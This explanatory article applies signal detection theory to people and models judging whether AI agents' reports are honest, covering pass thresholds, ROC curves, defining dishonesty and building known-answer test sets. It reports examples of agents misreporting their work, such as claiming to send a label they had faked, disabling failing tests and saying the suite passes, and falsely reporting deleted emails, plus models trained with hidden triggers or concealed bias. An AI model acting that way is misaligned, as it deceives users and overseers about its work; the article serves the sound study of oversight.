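# Where to set the pass threshold when people judge whether an AI is trustworthy

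## What a pass threshold is and what it trades off

A pass threshold is the level of suspicion at which someone judging an AI system fails a case instead of passing it. It is also called a cutoff or, in psychology, a decision criterion. A case may be a reply to a user, a transcript of a long task, or a report the system wrote about its own work, and the evaluator may be judging honesty or safety. Evaluators rarely have proof either way, so they have to pass or fail a case based on how suspicious the clues make them.

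Every evaluator has a pass threshold, even if they have never thought about it, and it determines which mistakes they make. An evaluator with a strict threshold fails cases on little suspicion, including many trustworthy ones. Loosening the threshold lets more trustworthy cases pass, but also more untrustworthy ones. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under noisy evidence, quantifies this tradeoff. Engineers developed it for radar in the early 1950s, and psychologists and radiologists have used it for decades.

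Suppose a team has to judge 1,000 reports by an AI agent. The agent does jobs such as fixing software, and after each job it reports what it did. The team either passes each report as honest or fails it. In 50 of the reports (5%), the agent is dishonest, for instance by claiming to have run tests that it never ran. The team doesn't know how many reports are dishonest or which ones.

### Why the evidence overlaps

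Honest and dishonest reports can look alike, which makes the team's job hard. An agent that did its work properly may still describe it vaguely or report a surprising but true result, while a dishonest report may be fluent and consistent, with plausible figures. Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the same difficulty with glaucoma, a disease that usually comes with high pressure in the eye. In their example, normal eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will treat some healthy eyes and miss some diseased ones, however carefully he takes the reading.

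Signal detection theory assumes that an observer combines all the clues into a single number, which here represents how suspicious the evaluator is. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone on a foggy street who hears what may be footsteps, sees what may be an outline, and must decide whether anyone is there. Even when the truth stays the same, the strength of the evidence varies between occasions, partly because the fog and the sounds differ and partly because the observer's own responses do. Both kinds of variation affect the team, since honest reports differ from one another and the same evaluator may find the same page more worrying on Friday than on Monday.

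The theory represents honest and dishonest reports as two bell curves on one horizontal scale of suspicion. The left-hand curve shows how often honest reports arouse each level of suspicion, and the right-hand curve shows the same for dishonest reports. In the simplest version, the curves are equally wide. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the evaluators' discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". (Psychologists also call it sensitivity, but in medicine that word means the share of sick people a test detects.) At d′ = 0, the curves coincide and the evaluators do no better than chance. The further apart the curves are, the fewer reports fall in the doubtful region between them.

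Let the team's d′ be 1.5, a figure it could estimate by testing itself on reports whose honesty someone has established independently. Put the peak of the honest curve at 0 on the scale and the peak of the dishonest curve at 1.5. The curves then cross halfway, at 0.75, and the 1,000 reports spread out like this, with the counts rounded to add up:

| Level of suspicion | Honest reports | Dishonest reports |
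|---|---|---|
| Below −0.25 | 381 | 2 |
| −0.25 to 0.75 | 354 | 9 |
| 0.75 to 1.75 | 177 | 19 |
| Above 1.75 | 38 | 20 |
| Total | 950 | 50 |

Even among the reports that worry the team most, those above 1.75, honest ones outnumber dishonest ones by almost two to one, because there are nineteen times as many honest reports as dishonest ones overall.

### Four outcomes and one line

The threshold is a vertical line across the two curves. The team fails every report on the line or to its right and passes every report to its left, so there are four possible outcomes. A dishonest report that fails is a catch, or a "hit" in signal detection theory. A dishonest report that passes is a false pass, or "miss". An honest report that fails is a false failure, or "false alarm". An honest report that passes is a "correct rejection", a confusing term that refers to the observer rejecting the idea that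 something is wrong.

Two rates describe all four outcomes. The catch rate is the share of dishonest reports that the team fails, and the false-failure rate is the share of honest reports that it fails. The other reports pass, so a catch rate of 0.77 means that 0.23 of the dishonest reports passed.

The criterion, c, gives the position of the line. It is the distance in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two peaks, with negative values on the strict side and positive values on the lenient side. (Landy measures his c from the peak of the left-hand curve instead, so a line at the midpoint, where c is 0 by the usual definition, would be at 0.75 by his.) For two bell curves of equal width, the rates follow from d′ and c:

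catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-failure rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(x) stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, a value that any spreadsheet can supply. With d′ at 1.5, three positions of the line give these results:

| Threshold | Catch rate | False-failure rate | Dishonest reports caught | False passes | False failures | Correct decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
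| Strict, c = −1 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 48 | 2 | 569 | 429 |
| Midpoint, c = 0 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 39 | 11 | 215 | 774 |
| Lenient, c = +1 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 20 | 30 | 38 | 932 |

In all three rows, the same people read the same reports, with the same ability to tell honest from dishonest ones. At the strict setting, they pass only 2 of the 50 dishonest reports but fail well over half of the honest ones. At the lenient setting, they fail only 38 honest reports but pass 30 dishonest ones.

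The tradeoff also gets worse as the threshold gets stricter. When the team moves from the lenient threshold to the midpoint, it catches 19 more dishonest reports and wrongly fails 177 more honest ones, about nine for each extra catch. From the midpoint to the strict threshold, it catches only 9 more dishonest reports and wrongly fails 354 more honest ones, nearly forty for each extra catch. Whether forty is too many depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A formula combines those harms with the base rate to find the best threshold.

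Swets and his coauthors describe the same trade-off in breast cancer screening. In their example, a radiologist who calls for further tests whenever the probability of cancer reaches 5% detects 80 of every 100 cancers but also calls back 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the cutoff to 2% raises the figures to 95 and 50. Both pairs correspond to a d′ of about 1.7, so the radiologist is no better at reading the images at 2% than at 5%. Swets and his coauthors call the 2% cutoff more "lenient" because it takes less evidence to say yes. The terms are reversed for a team that passes or fails reports, where an evaluator who needs little evidence to raise the alarm is the strict one.

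### The ROC curve

The team could set the threshold anywhere, not only at the three positions in the table. If it moved the threshold all the way from right to left and plotted the catch rate against the false-failure rate at each position, the points would form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts in the lower left corner of the plot, where the team passes everything and both rates are zero, and ends in the upper right corner, where the team fails everything. For a d′ of 1.5, it runs through the three pairs of rates in the table. For a d′ of zero, it is the straight diagonal between the corners, along which any increase in the catch rate comes with an equal increase in the false-failure rate.

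*Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine* (Metz, Starr and Lusted, 1976) explains the curve through a single radiologist looking for lesions. With the same eyes and the same images, he can work near the lower left of the curve by reporting a lesion only when it looks very convincing, or near the upper right by reporting anything that resembles one.

The rate of exchange worsens because the curve bends. Ashby and Wenger (2023) prove in *Statistical Decision Theory* that the slope of the ROC curve at any point equals the height of the right-hand bell curve at the threshold divided by the height of the left-hand one. In the team's case that ratio is about 4.5 at the lenient threshold, 1 at the midpoint and 0.22 at the strict one. As the team gets stricter, a larger share of the additional reports it fails are honest.

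Changing the threshold only moves the team along its curve, so it can't reduce false passes and false failures together. To do that, the team has to raise d′, which means pulling the two bell curves apart. If the team could check each report against a log of what the agent actually did, and d′ rose from 1.5 to 2.5, then at the midpoint it would catch 45 dishonest reports instead of 39 and wrongly fail 100 honest ones instead of 215. Swets and colleagues treat better evidence as one way to improve diagnosis and a threshold suited to the base rate and the consequences of each error as another. When they wrote, in 2000, researchers had tried many ways of improving the evidence but had made relatively few attempts to evaluate ways of choosing the threshold.

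Equal bell curves are a simplification. Dishonest reports could easily vary more than honest ones, since some lies are blatant and others are careful, and then the right-hand curve would be wider and the ROC curve lopsided. Ashby and Wenger note that many ROC curves from experiments are lopsided like this. If the bell curves really had unequal widths, reports with extremely low suspicion would also be more likely to be dishonest, and an ideal evaluator would fail the ones that look too clean. Experiments give little support to this, because the measured ROC curves nearly always keep bending the same way from end to end, as they should if more suspicion always means a higher chance that something is wrong. A single threshold is therefore a reasonable rule, even where the exact rates in the table would not hold.

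### Why percent correct hides the threshold

Scoring evaluators by how often they are right can mislead when dishonesty is rare, because percent correct then mostly measures how willing they are to pass reports. In the last column of the table, the team is right 43% of the time at the strict threshold, 77% at the midpoint and 93% at the lenient one, although its discrimination is the same throughout. A team that passed all 1,000 reports unread would be right 95% of the time.

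Mixing honest and dishonest reports in equal numbers removes that distortion, but the accuracy score still doesn't show how lenient a team is. On such a test the strict team and the lenient team would both score 68%, even though the strict team passes 4% of the dishonest reports and the lenient team passes 60%. Iliana Samara, a psychologist at Leiden University, observes that researchers across psychology still interpret yes-or-no judgments using raw accuracy, which mixes discrimination with response bias and shifts with the base rate.

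A change in the score is just as hard to interpret. Ashby and Wenger point out that accuracy is likely to change both when people see better and when they only decide differently, so accuracy alone cannot show which happened. Metz and colleagues had already faced this problem in practice when comparing two imaging systems. If a radiologist finds more lesions with one system but also raises more false alarms, the system may give clearer images, or the radiologist may have adopted a different threshold while using it, perhaps without noticing. Choosing which system to buy requires an analysis that separates these two explanations.

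A recent experiment with AI models as the evaluators shows how far a threshold can shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a list of requirements and a set of customer reviews. Some recommendations were correct and others broke one requirement, and the models always saw the review that exposed the error. The researchers kept these materials fixed and varied whether each review carried a label naming its restaurant. They also varied the account of how another AI had reached its recommendation, from no account at all to a long one full of claims about verification. Pooled over the five models, the catch rate never fell below 99.3%, but the false-failure rate of the most susceptible model rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed. If that model's catch rate matched the average, its score on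 an even mix of correct and faulty recommendations would have dropped from about 71% to 52%. A manager who saw only the score would conclude that the model had stopped noticing errors, when it was actually rejecting nearly everything.

The effect was concentrated in three models with openly downloadable weights, while two of Anthropic's Claude models barely changed. Labeling the reviews sharply reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to a stricter threshold, which is consistent with the direction of the errors. But the planted errors were so easy to find that the catch rate had no room to rise, so it is hard to rule out that the susceptible model also lost some discrimination.

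### From radar to the oversight of AI

The terms hit, miss and false alarm go back to the Second World War. Ashby and Wenger recount that crews had to decide whether a signal came from an enemy submarine and warranted a depth charge. Signal detection theory was developed about a decade later, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Michigan at about the same time. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who watches a varying voltage and must decide whether it is noise alone or noise with a signal in it. They asked what method the observer should use and what receiver would carry it out.

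Peterson and Birdsall belonged to Michigan's Electronic Defense Group. According to Acoustics Today (2021), their colleague Spike Tanner applied the mathematics to human perception, and John Swets and David Green extended it to a general theory of how people detect sights and sounds. *The human use of information* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) reported two vision experiments in which people came close to the behavior that would maximize their expected gain. Older psychology had treated a threshold as a fixed property of the senses, so a light was either strong enough to see or it was not. In the new theory, the observer chooses the threshold and can move it when the stakes change, which is why an organization can hope to set one for its evaluators.

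Doctors took up the method in the 1960s, largely through the radiologist Lee Lusted. By 2000 Swets and colleagues were applying it to cracks in airplane wings, HIV tests and predictions of whether psychiatric patients would be violent. They included judging whether a person is lying among the yes-or-no diagnoses that share the same structure.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed analyzing human oversight of AI in this way. Laws and ethical guidelines in many countries call for such oversight in high-risk settings. The paper argues that for oversight to be effective, people must reliably detect errors, in which it includes unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. It divides this ability into two parts: how well people can tell an error from a sound output, and how readily they report an error given the evidence they perceive. An overseer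 who cannot see errors needs better information or more training, while one who sees them and lets them pass needs different instructions or incentives.

Whether an eye has glaucoma is a matter of fact, but people can disagree about whether a decision was unfair, so Langer and colleagues require the analyst to choose a standard of fairness before counting hits and misses. They give examples of features of the task, the system and the person that may affect discrimination or the threshold, and leave it to future research to find out which ones do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) take the same view of monitoring in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by twenty researchers, including Baum. They describe overseers as gathering evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in, and acknowledge that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood.

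Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested the effect of how an AI assistant presents its help. They asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present among sixteen words. Some worked alone, while others had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time and either recommended an answer or only offered ways to explore the evidence. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the threshold did. People who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, by 0.19 standard deviations for a recommendation alone and 0.34 for one with an explanation. For people who received only the tools for exploring the evidence, the shift was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. People who knew more about the subject discriminated better, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold.

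The participants were members of the public who solved twenty puzzles each, and their readiness to see a theme is not obviously comparable to a readiness to pass a report. But Benk and Miller do show that the design of a screen can change people's threshold without changing their accuracy. An evaluation team that uses an AI assistant to pre-screen reports could be applying a different threshold from the one it chose, and it couldn't detect this from its percent correct.

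## Defining untrustworthy behaviour and collecting cases with known answers

The example of the 1,000 reports assumed that exactly 50 were dishonest. In practice, someone has to decide what makes a report dishonest before anyone can count a false pass, and two careful people may decide differently. To find out how often its evaluators are wrong, the team also needs reports it already knows to be honest or dishonest.

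### What the team judges and what a failure leads to

An evaluator can judge a single reply, a whole transcript or the model behind them. Suppose an agent makes twenty statements during a job and one is false. Its error rate by statement is 5%, but an evaluator who judges the whole transcript may fail the entire job. The agent might also correct the false statement before it finishes.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) judge whole transcripts for this reason. Their benchmark gives AI agents everyday jobs in simulated apps and puts them under pressure, for example by capping how often they can query a service. An AI judge then compares what each agent told the user with a record of what it did. The judge notes when each misleading statement appears and whether the agent later corrected it. The result of an action counts as something the agent knew only from the next turn onward.

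Honesty is also separate from success at the task. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the agent had to forward a return label for a cabinet to the user's friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another created a text file with the label's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task.

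The team also has to decide what happens when a report fails. Swets and colleagues note that a diagnosis can be a choice between acting and not acting, or may involve several possible actions, each with its own threshold. The team could send moderately suspicious reports to a second reader and reject only the highly suspicious ones. The choice of action also affects how the team defines untrustworthy behaviour. If the team will only redo the work, it needs to know whether the report is false, but not why. If it will withdraw the agent, it will also want to know whether the falsehood was a slip or part of a pattern of deceit.

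### False, misleading or dishonest

In one borderline report, an agent fixes a bug and writes, "The test suite now runs without failures." The log shows that three of the forty tests failed, and that the agent then disabled those three and ran the rest.

If the team fails only false reports, this report passes, because the suite did run without failures. If the team fails misleading reports, it fails, because most readers would conclude that all forty tests had passed. If the team fails only reports meant to deceive, the result depends on why the agent switched the tests off. The agent may have been hiding the failures, or it may have thought the tests were out of date and left out a detail that seemed minor.

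Researchers have used several of these definitions. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) told its annotators not to infer intent and to call a reply deceptive if it leaves the reader with a wrong impression, even when every statement in it is true. The guidelines in *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025) instead require annotators to decide whether the model misled on purpose, using its written reasoning as evidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) labelled one set of transcripts by the effect on the participant. A conversation with a dishonest AI counted as deceptive if the participant abandoned a correct answer or lost more than 20 percent of their confidence in it. By that standard, the report about the skipped tests could deceive a busy manager but not an engineer who reads the log.

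Intent is the hardest of these to establish. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly skeptical, habit is the likelier explanation. The equivalent test for a model is to change the information it has about its reader and see whether what it says changes too. Smith and his coauthors argue that the field still lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

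Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving intent out of their definition. They call a report deceptive if it materially misleads the user about the task, the agent's actions or the outcome. They distinguish three forms: a false claim that the record contradicts, evasive wording about a problem the agent had already observed, and silence about an important fact the agent already knew. They do not count an agent as deceptive if it openly reports a failure.

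The team in the running example can adopt a similar rule, under which a report is dishonest if it materially misleads the reader about something the agent had already observed or done. The report about the skipped tests fails, but a report that repeats a faulty tool's output in good faith passes. The team can apply this rule by checking reports against a log, but the rule does not distinguish a scheming agent from a careless one.

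### Two meanings of "criteria"

People use "criteria" to mean both the definition of what should fail and the amount of evidence an evaluator needs before failing it. The criterion c in signal detection theory refers to the amount of evidence. Confusing the two meanings leads to the wrong remedy, since a clearer definition won't help an evaluator who understands the rule but demands near-certainty.

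Suppose two evaluators disagree about the report on the skipped tests. The team can show both of them the log, which removes any doubt about what happened. If they still disagree, they define untrustworthy behaviour differently. If they now agree, they probably differed over how much suspicion justifies failing the AI.

Changing the definition of dishonesty moves reports from one of the two bell curves to the other, whereas changing the threshold moves only the line. If the team widened its definition from false reports to include misleading ones, it would count more reports as dishonest even though the agent's behaviour had not changed.

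### How definitions change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, an early study of AI evaluation, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people revise their definitions as they grade. The study's nine participants, recruited through Twitter, had all built software on language models. The standard task was to evaluate a model's attempts to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. Participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggested criteria they could edit, and graded answers with a thumbs up or down. They thought aloud as they worked, for up to 40 minutes.

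Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for instance, began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One participant reported giving bad grades to answers that didn't seem bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

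Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". The threshold can drift too, but that needs a different check. They conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before grading begins. That is a strong claim to base on nine people in single sessions, and the study didn't measure whether the revised criteria were better. Still, the same thing could plausibly happen with honesty. A team could write a sensible rule about false claims and not think of skipped tests until it came across some.

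In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers), ten lay users and five AI models wrote criteria for answers to questions about nutrition or mathematics, then read three answers to each question and revised their criteria. The human participants often added criteria because an answer contained an error or left something out. One dietitian, for example, added a criterion ruling out the paleo diet after reading an answer that recommended it. The AI models did not react to faults in this way.

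The three groups' criteria also became more alike after they read the answers, because everyone drew on features those answers happened to have, such as clear headings or an encouraging tone. Szymanski and colleagues see a risk of overfitting, since criteria derived from flawed answers can allow the same flaws. The study confirms that people revise their criteria, but it can't show how much they would have done so unprompted, because the interviewers asked them to refine or add to their lists.

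Practice doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that chatbot evaluators grew more familiar with the criteria over several rounds but did not clearly apply them better. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but tended to reward the number of sources more than their quality. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a scoring tool called Attune, adds that the criteria people discover while reading must also combine into rules that give every case a score, including the awkward ones.

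The team should therefore write its definition first, try it on a small batch of reports, revise it and then finalise it. It should also regrade the batch under the final version, much as Shankar and colleagues suggest when they compare evaluators to teachers who update a marking scheme partway through a pile of assignments. The team shouldn't later use the reports that shaped the definition to test the evaluators, who have already discussed them.

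### When a report is partly dishonest

Even a settled definition leaves some cases near its edge. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) extends signal detection theory so that a case can belong partly to each category. Its main example is air traffic control. Under the rule it uses, two aircraft are in conflict when they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, but controllers also worry about aircraft slightly further apart. The fuzzy version therefore gives each situation a value s between 0 and 1 for how far it counts as a conflict. A collision scores 1, a horizontal separation of 5 miles scores 0.9, and 10 miles scores 0.5.

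The observer's response also has a value, r, from 0 for a clear no to 1 for a clear yes. In this report's terms, each case then divides among the four outcomes as follows:

catch = min(s, r)

false pass = max(s − r, 0)

false failure = max(r − s, 0)

correct pass = min(1 − s, 1 − r)

The four values always add up to 1. If the team rates the report about the skipped tests as 0.6 dishonest and an evaluator rates it 0.9, the report counts as 0.6 of a catch, 0.3 of a false failure and 0.1 of a correct pass. The catch rate for a set of reports is the sum of the catch values divided by the sum of the team's ratings, s. The false-failure rate is the sum of the false-failure values divided by the sum of 1 − s.

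The value s measures degree, not probability. A report with an s of 0.6 is a partial case even when the team knows all the facts. A report with a 60% chance of containing an outright lie either contains one or doesn't, and the team doesn't know which.

The method works less well when evaluators can only pass or fail a report, so that r is always 0 or 1. Four invented reports show why:

| Report | s | Decision | Catch | False pass | False failure | Correct pass |
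|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes tests that never ran | 1.0 | Fail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves out the skipped tests | 0.6 | Fail | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Is vague about one minor test | 0.2 | Pass | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Is complete and accurate | 0 | Pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The evaluator has made the closest possible decision on every report, yet the catch rate is only 0.89 and the false-failure rate is 0.18. An evaluator who received more borderline reports would score even worse. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They suggest collecting graded responses, such as confidence ratings, or rounding s to 0 or 1 and using the ordinary method. The analyst can also leave out the middle cases or repeat the analysis with different rounding cutoffs.

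Fuzzy detection is therefore most useful when the property comes in degrees and evaluators can answer in degrees, as in a study of how severely people rate half-truths. The ordinary method is simpler and works nearly as well when most cases are clear. Honesty also has no natural scale like the distance between two aircraft, so someone has to choose values such as 0.6. Since the team must pass or fail each report, it would do better to keep yes-or-no labels, mark the borderline reports and check whether relabelling them changes its results.

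### Where known answers come from

The team can create cases with known answers itself by planting errors, such as a false claim in an honest report. It then knows exactly what is wrong, but the cases cover only the kinds of falsehood it thought of, and these may be too easy, as they were in the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues. Editing can also leave traces. For another data set, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* created honest comparison cases by cutting deceptive conversations off before the deception and generating new endings. This kept their length and structure similar, but evaluators could conceivably learn to recognize generated endings instead of honesty.

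A related method instructs a model to play a liar. Smith and colleagues object that a model following such an instruction may not intend to deceive anyone. They also show that a prompt can appear to change what a model believes, so an apparent lie may be sincere. These objections are serious for studies of strategic deception, but they matter less under the team's definition, because a report that misdescribes the agent's work misleads the reader whatever the motive.

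Models trained to misbehave can supply many examples in their own words, but the training may instill a reflex that has little in common with deception by a capable agent. Smith and colleagues mention a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, which is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. A model that summarized loan applications is a less obvious case. Its training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities and penalized it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically. It may have been concealing its reasons, or it may only have learned a habit of phrasing. Evaluators who catch models like these could still miss one that adapts its story to the reader.

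Confirmed incidents have the advantage of being real, but they include only the deceptions that came to light, so the most skillful ones are missing. Confirming that a report was honest is harder, because the absence of complaints proves little. Swets and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in medicine, where surgery and tissue analysis can confirm a cancer but the evidence for its absence is often years without symptoms. They consider lie detection worse, because courts make mistakes and even confessions can be false.

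An execution record can confirm a deception without the wait. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread, but the record shows that it used up its email query quota and deleted nothing. However, the AI judge that compares reports with records can also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, and it was also one of the nine models under test. It labeled its own reports deceptive relatively often, so it didn't obviously favor itself, but three votes from the same model could easily repeat one error.

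Expert panels can judge cases that no record settles, though experts don't always agree. For *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), two researchers labeled 100 responses to software engineering tasks and disagreed on nine, which a third researcher decided. In *DECOR* (2026), two specialists labeled 600 scenarios. Their agreement was above 0.8 in most subject areas but only 0.55 for responses about education, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Four Bridges* (2026), three people classified an AI player's behavior in 24 runs of a game. Their agreement was 0.71 on a similar scale, which by convention supports only tentative conclusions. Experts can also agree and be wrong, since two who read the same fluent report may both believe it if they have no log to check it against.

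### Keeping the truth independent and the cases hard enough

Swets and colleagues insist that the method under test must not help to determine the truth. If researchers measure the accuracy of magnetic resonance imaging but use all the available evidence, including the scans, to decide which patients are ill, the measured accuracy will be too high. The team would make the same mistake if it labeled reports using the agent's log and then tested how well evaluators judge them using the same log. An error in the log would lead to a wrong label and the same wrong judgment from evaluators, and the team would score that judgment as correct. The team needs a separate record to label the reports, such as one kept by the server that runs the tests.

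The team also shouldn't let its method of confirming cases determine which cases it tests. Swets and colleagues warn that if a study includes only patients who reach surgery, its sample will tend to contain the cancers that were easiest to see. The team would make the same mistake if it tested evaluators only on the blatant lies that customers noticed. With a d′ of 1.5 and the threshold at the midpoint, its evaluators catch 39 of the 50 dishonest reports. If the known-answer lies were one standard deviation more suspicious, the same evaluators would catch 96% of them. The team would then estimate its d′ at 2.5 and wrongly expect to catch 48 of the 50.

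An easy test can also hide an improvement. In a mammography study that Swets and colleagues report, a statistical aid raised radiologists' accuracy by only 0.02 over all 146 cases, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the 56 most difficult cases, it raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.72.

Selection can also make a test too hard. If a transcript counts as deceptive only when it changed a participant's mind, the test leaves out the lies that participants saw through and keeps only the convincing ones.

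Random labeling mistakes usually make evaluators look worse than they are. If a test has equal numbers of reports labeled honest and dishonest, and a random 10% of each group is mislabeled, a team with a true d′ of 1.5 will measure about 1.2. Different faults in the known-answer cases push the estimate in different directions, so the team should use several sources of cases and calculate results separately for each.

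## Measuring how well evaluators tell trustworthy from untrustworthy

Once the team has reports with known answers, it can test its evaluators on them. The test should produce a d′ and a c for each evaluator. A pass or fail on each report is enough to calculate both, but it gives only one point on the ROC curve. If evaluators instead rate how suspicious each report is, the team can get several points from the same reports.

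### From ratings to a curve

The team mixes the honest and dishonest reports in random order and gives evaluators the tools and time they would have in real work. Each evaluator rates every report from 1 (almost certainly honest) to 5 (almost certainly dishonest) and learns the answers only at the end. Suppose one evaluator rates 100 reports of each kind:

| Rating | Honest reports | Dishonest reports |
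|---|---|---|
| 1, almost certainly honest | 50 | 7 |
| 2, probably honest | 27 | 16 |
| 3, unsure | 12 | 17 |
| 4, probably dishonest | 9 | 29 |
| 5, almost certainly dishonest | 2 | 31 |

Swets and colleagues recommend treating a scale like this as several thresholds that the evaluator holds at once. The analyst first counts only the 5s as failures, which gives a catch rate of 0.31 and a false-failure rate of 0.02. Counting the 4s as failures too gives 0.60 and 0.11, and so on down the scale. Five ratings have four boundaries between them, so they give four points on the ROC curve. Each point has its own d′ and c:

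d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-failure rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-failure rate)]

The function z is the inverse of Φ. It takes a share and returns the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.77) is 0.74.

| Ratings counted as failures | Catch rate | False-failure rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 0.31 | 0.02 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
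| 4 and 5 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 1.48 | 0.49 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 1.48 | 0.00 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.48 | −0.74 |

The threshold moves from very lenient to fairly strict, while d′ stays near 1.5. If this evaluator normally fails reports at a rating of 4 or above, their working threshold is about half a standard deviation on the lenient side.

The area under the ROC curve summarizes all four points in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. Swets and colleagues explain it as the share of pairs an evaluator gets right when shown one honest and one dishonest report and asked to pick the dishonest one. Of the 10,000 such pairs in the table, the dishonest report has the higher rating in 7,728 and the same rating in 1,309. If each tie counts as half a correct choice, the area is 0.84.

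For bell curves of equal width, d′ equals √2 × z(area). This formula gives 1.40 here, a little below the other estimates, because a five-point scale produces many ties. The area under a smooth curve would be 0.86 for a d′ of 1.5, but joining the points with straight lines cuts off part of it. Software that fits a smooth curve to all the ratings avoids most of this loss.

Researchers often collect graded ratings and then discard the grades. In *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, people rated videos on a six-point scale from truth to lie, but the analysis merged the ratings into two halves before calculating d′ and c, so it used only one of the five possible thresholds. A team that did the same wouldn't know how its evaluators would perform at the other thresholds, which it needs to know to choose one.

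The area also helps when an evaluator gives nearly every case the same verdict. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests whether language models can recognize AI-written text, derives d′ from the area because a model may call almost everything human and still rank the AI-written texts as slightly more suspect. The team could also copy a check from the study, which varies the order of the answer options and the stated share of AI texts (20, 50 or 80 percent). These changes should move only the threshold. If d′ changes too, the simple two-curve model does not fit the judgments.

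### When one kind of report varies more

The analyst can also use the ratings to check whether the two bell curves are equally wide, as the formula for d′ assumes. With two bell curves, plotting z(catch rate) against z(false-failure rate) gives a straight line whose slope is the spread of the honest reports divided by the spread of the dishonest ones. In the example, the slope is about 0.96, which is close to 1, so the assumption is reasonable.

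Suppose instead that the dishonest reports were one and a half times as spread out as the honest ones, with the peaks still 1.5 apart. A lenient evaluator with a false-failure rate of 0.02 would then have a measured d′ of 1.67. If the same evaluator became strict enough to fail half of the honest reports, the measured d′ would fall to 1.00. The team might conclude that the evaluator had become worse at spotting dishonesty, even though only the threshold had moved. The area under the curve would be 0.80 in both cases, so it is the safer summary when the slope is far from 1. Swets and colleagues note that small variations in the curve's shape have relatively little effect on the area.

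### Sampling error and perfect scores

An estimate from 200 reports is less precise than it looks. For a single boundary, the uncertainty in d′ follows from the catch rate C, the false-failure rate F, and the numbers of dishonest and honest reports, n₁ and n₀:

(standard error of d′)² = C(1 − C) / [n₁ × φ(z(C))²] + F(1 − F) / [n₀ × φ(z(F))²]

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve. At the middle boundary, the standard error is 0.20, so the 95% confidence interval for d′ runs from about 1.1 to 1.9. With 25 reports of each kind, it would run from 0.7 to 2.3, a range that includes both poor and very good evaluators. With 400 of each, it would run from 1.3 to 1.7.

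A computer can estimate the uncertainty in the area by resampling, or "bootstrapping". It draws 100 honest and 100 dishonest reports at random from the test set, returning each report before the next draw, and recalculates the area. The spread of the results over many repetitions shows how much the estimate depends on which reports happened to be in the test. This leaves out differences between evaluators, so a team that wants to generalize to future evaluators should resample the evaluators too.

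Pooling everyone's verdicts to gain precision lowers d′ when evaluators have different thresholds. Suppose two evaluators both have a d′ of 1.5, but one has c at −1 and the other at +1. Together they catch 68% of the dishonest reports and fail 32% of the honest ones, which corresponds to a d′ of only 0.94. Thresholds are likely to differ in practice, since *Plausibility as Failure* found that even on a simplified task, chatbot evaluators kept personal thresholds for what was good enough. The team should therefore calculate d′ for each evaluator and then average the results.

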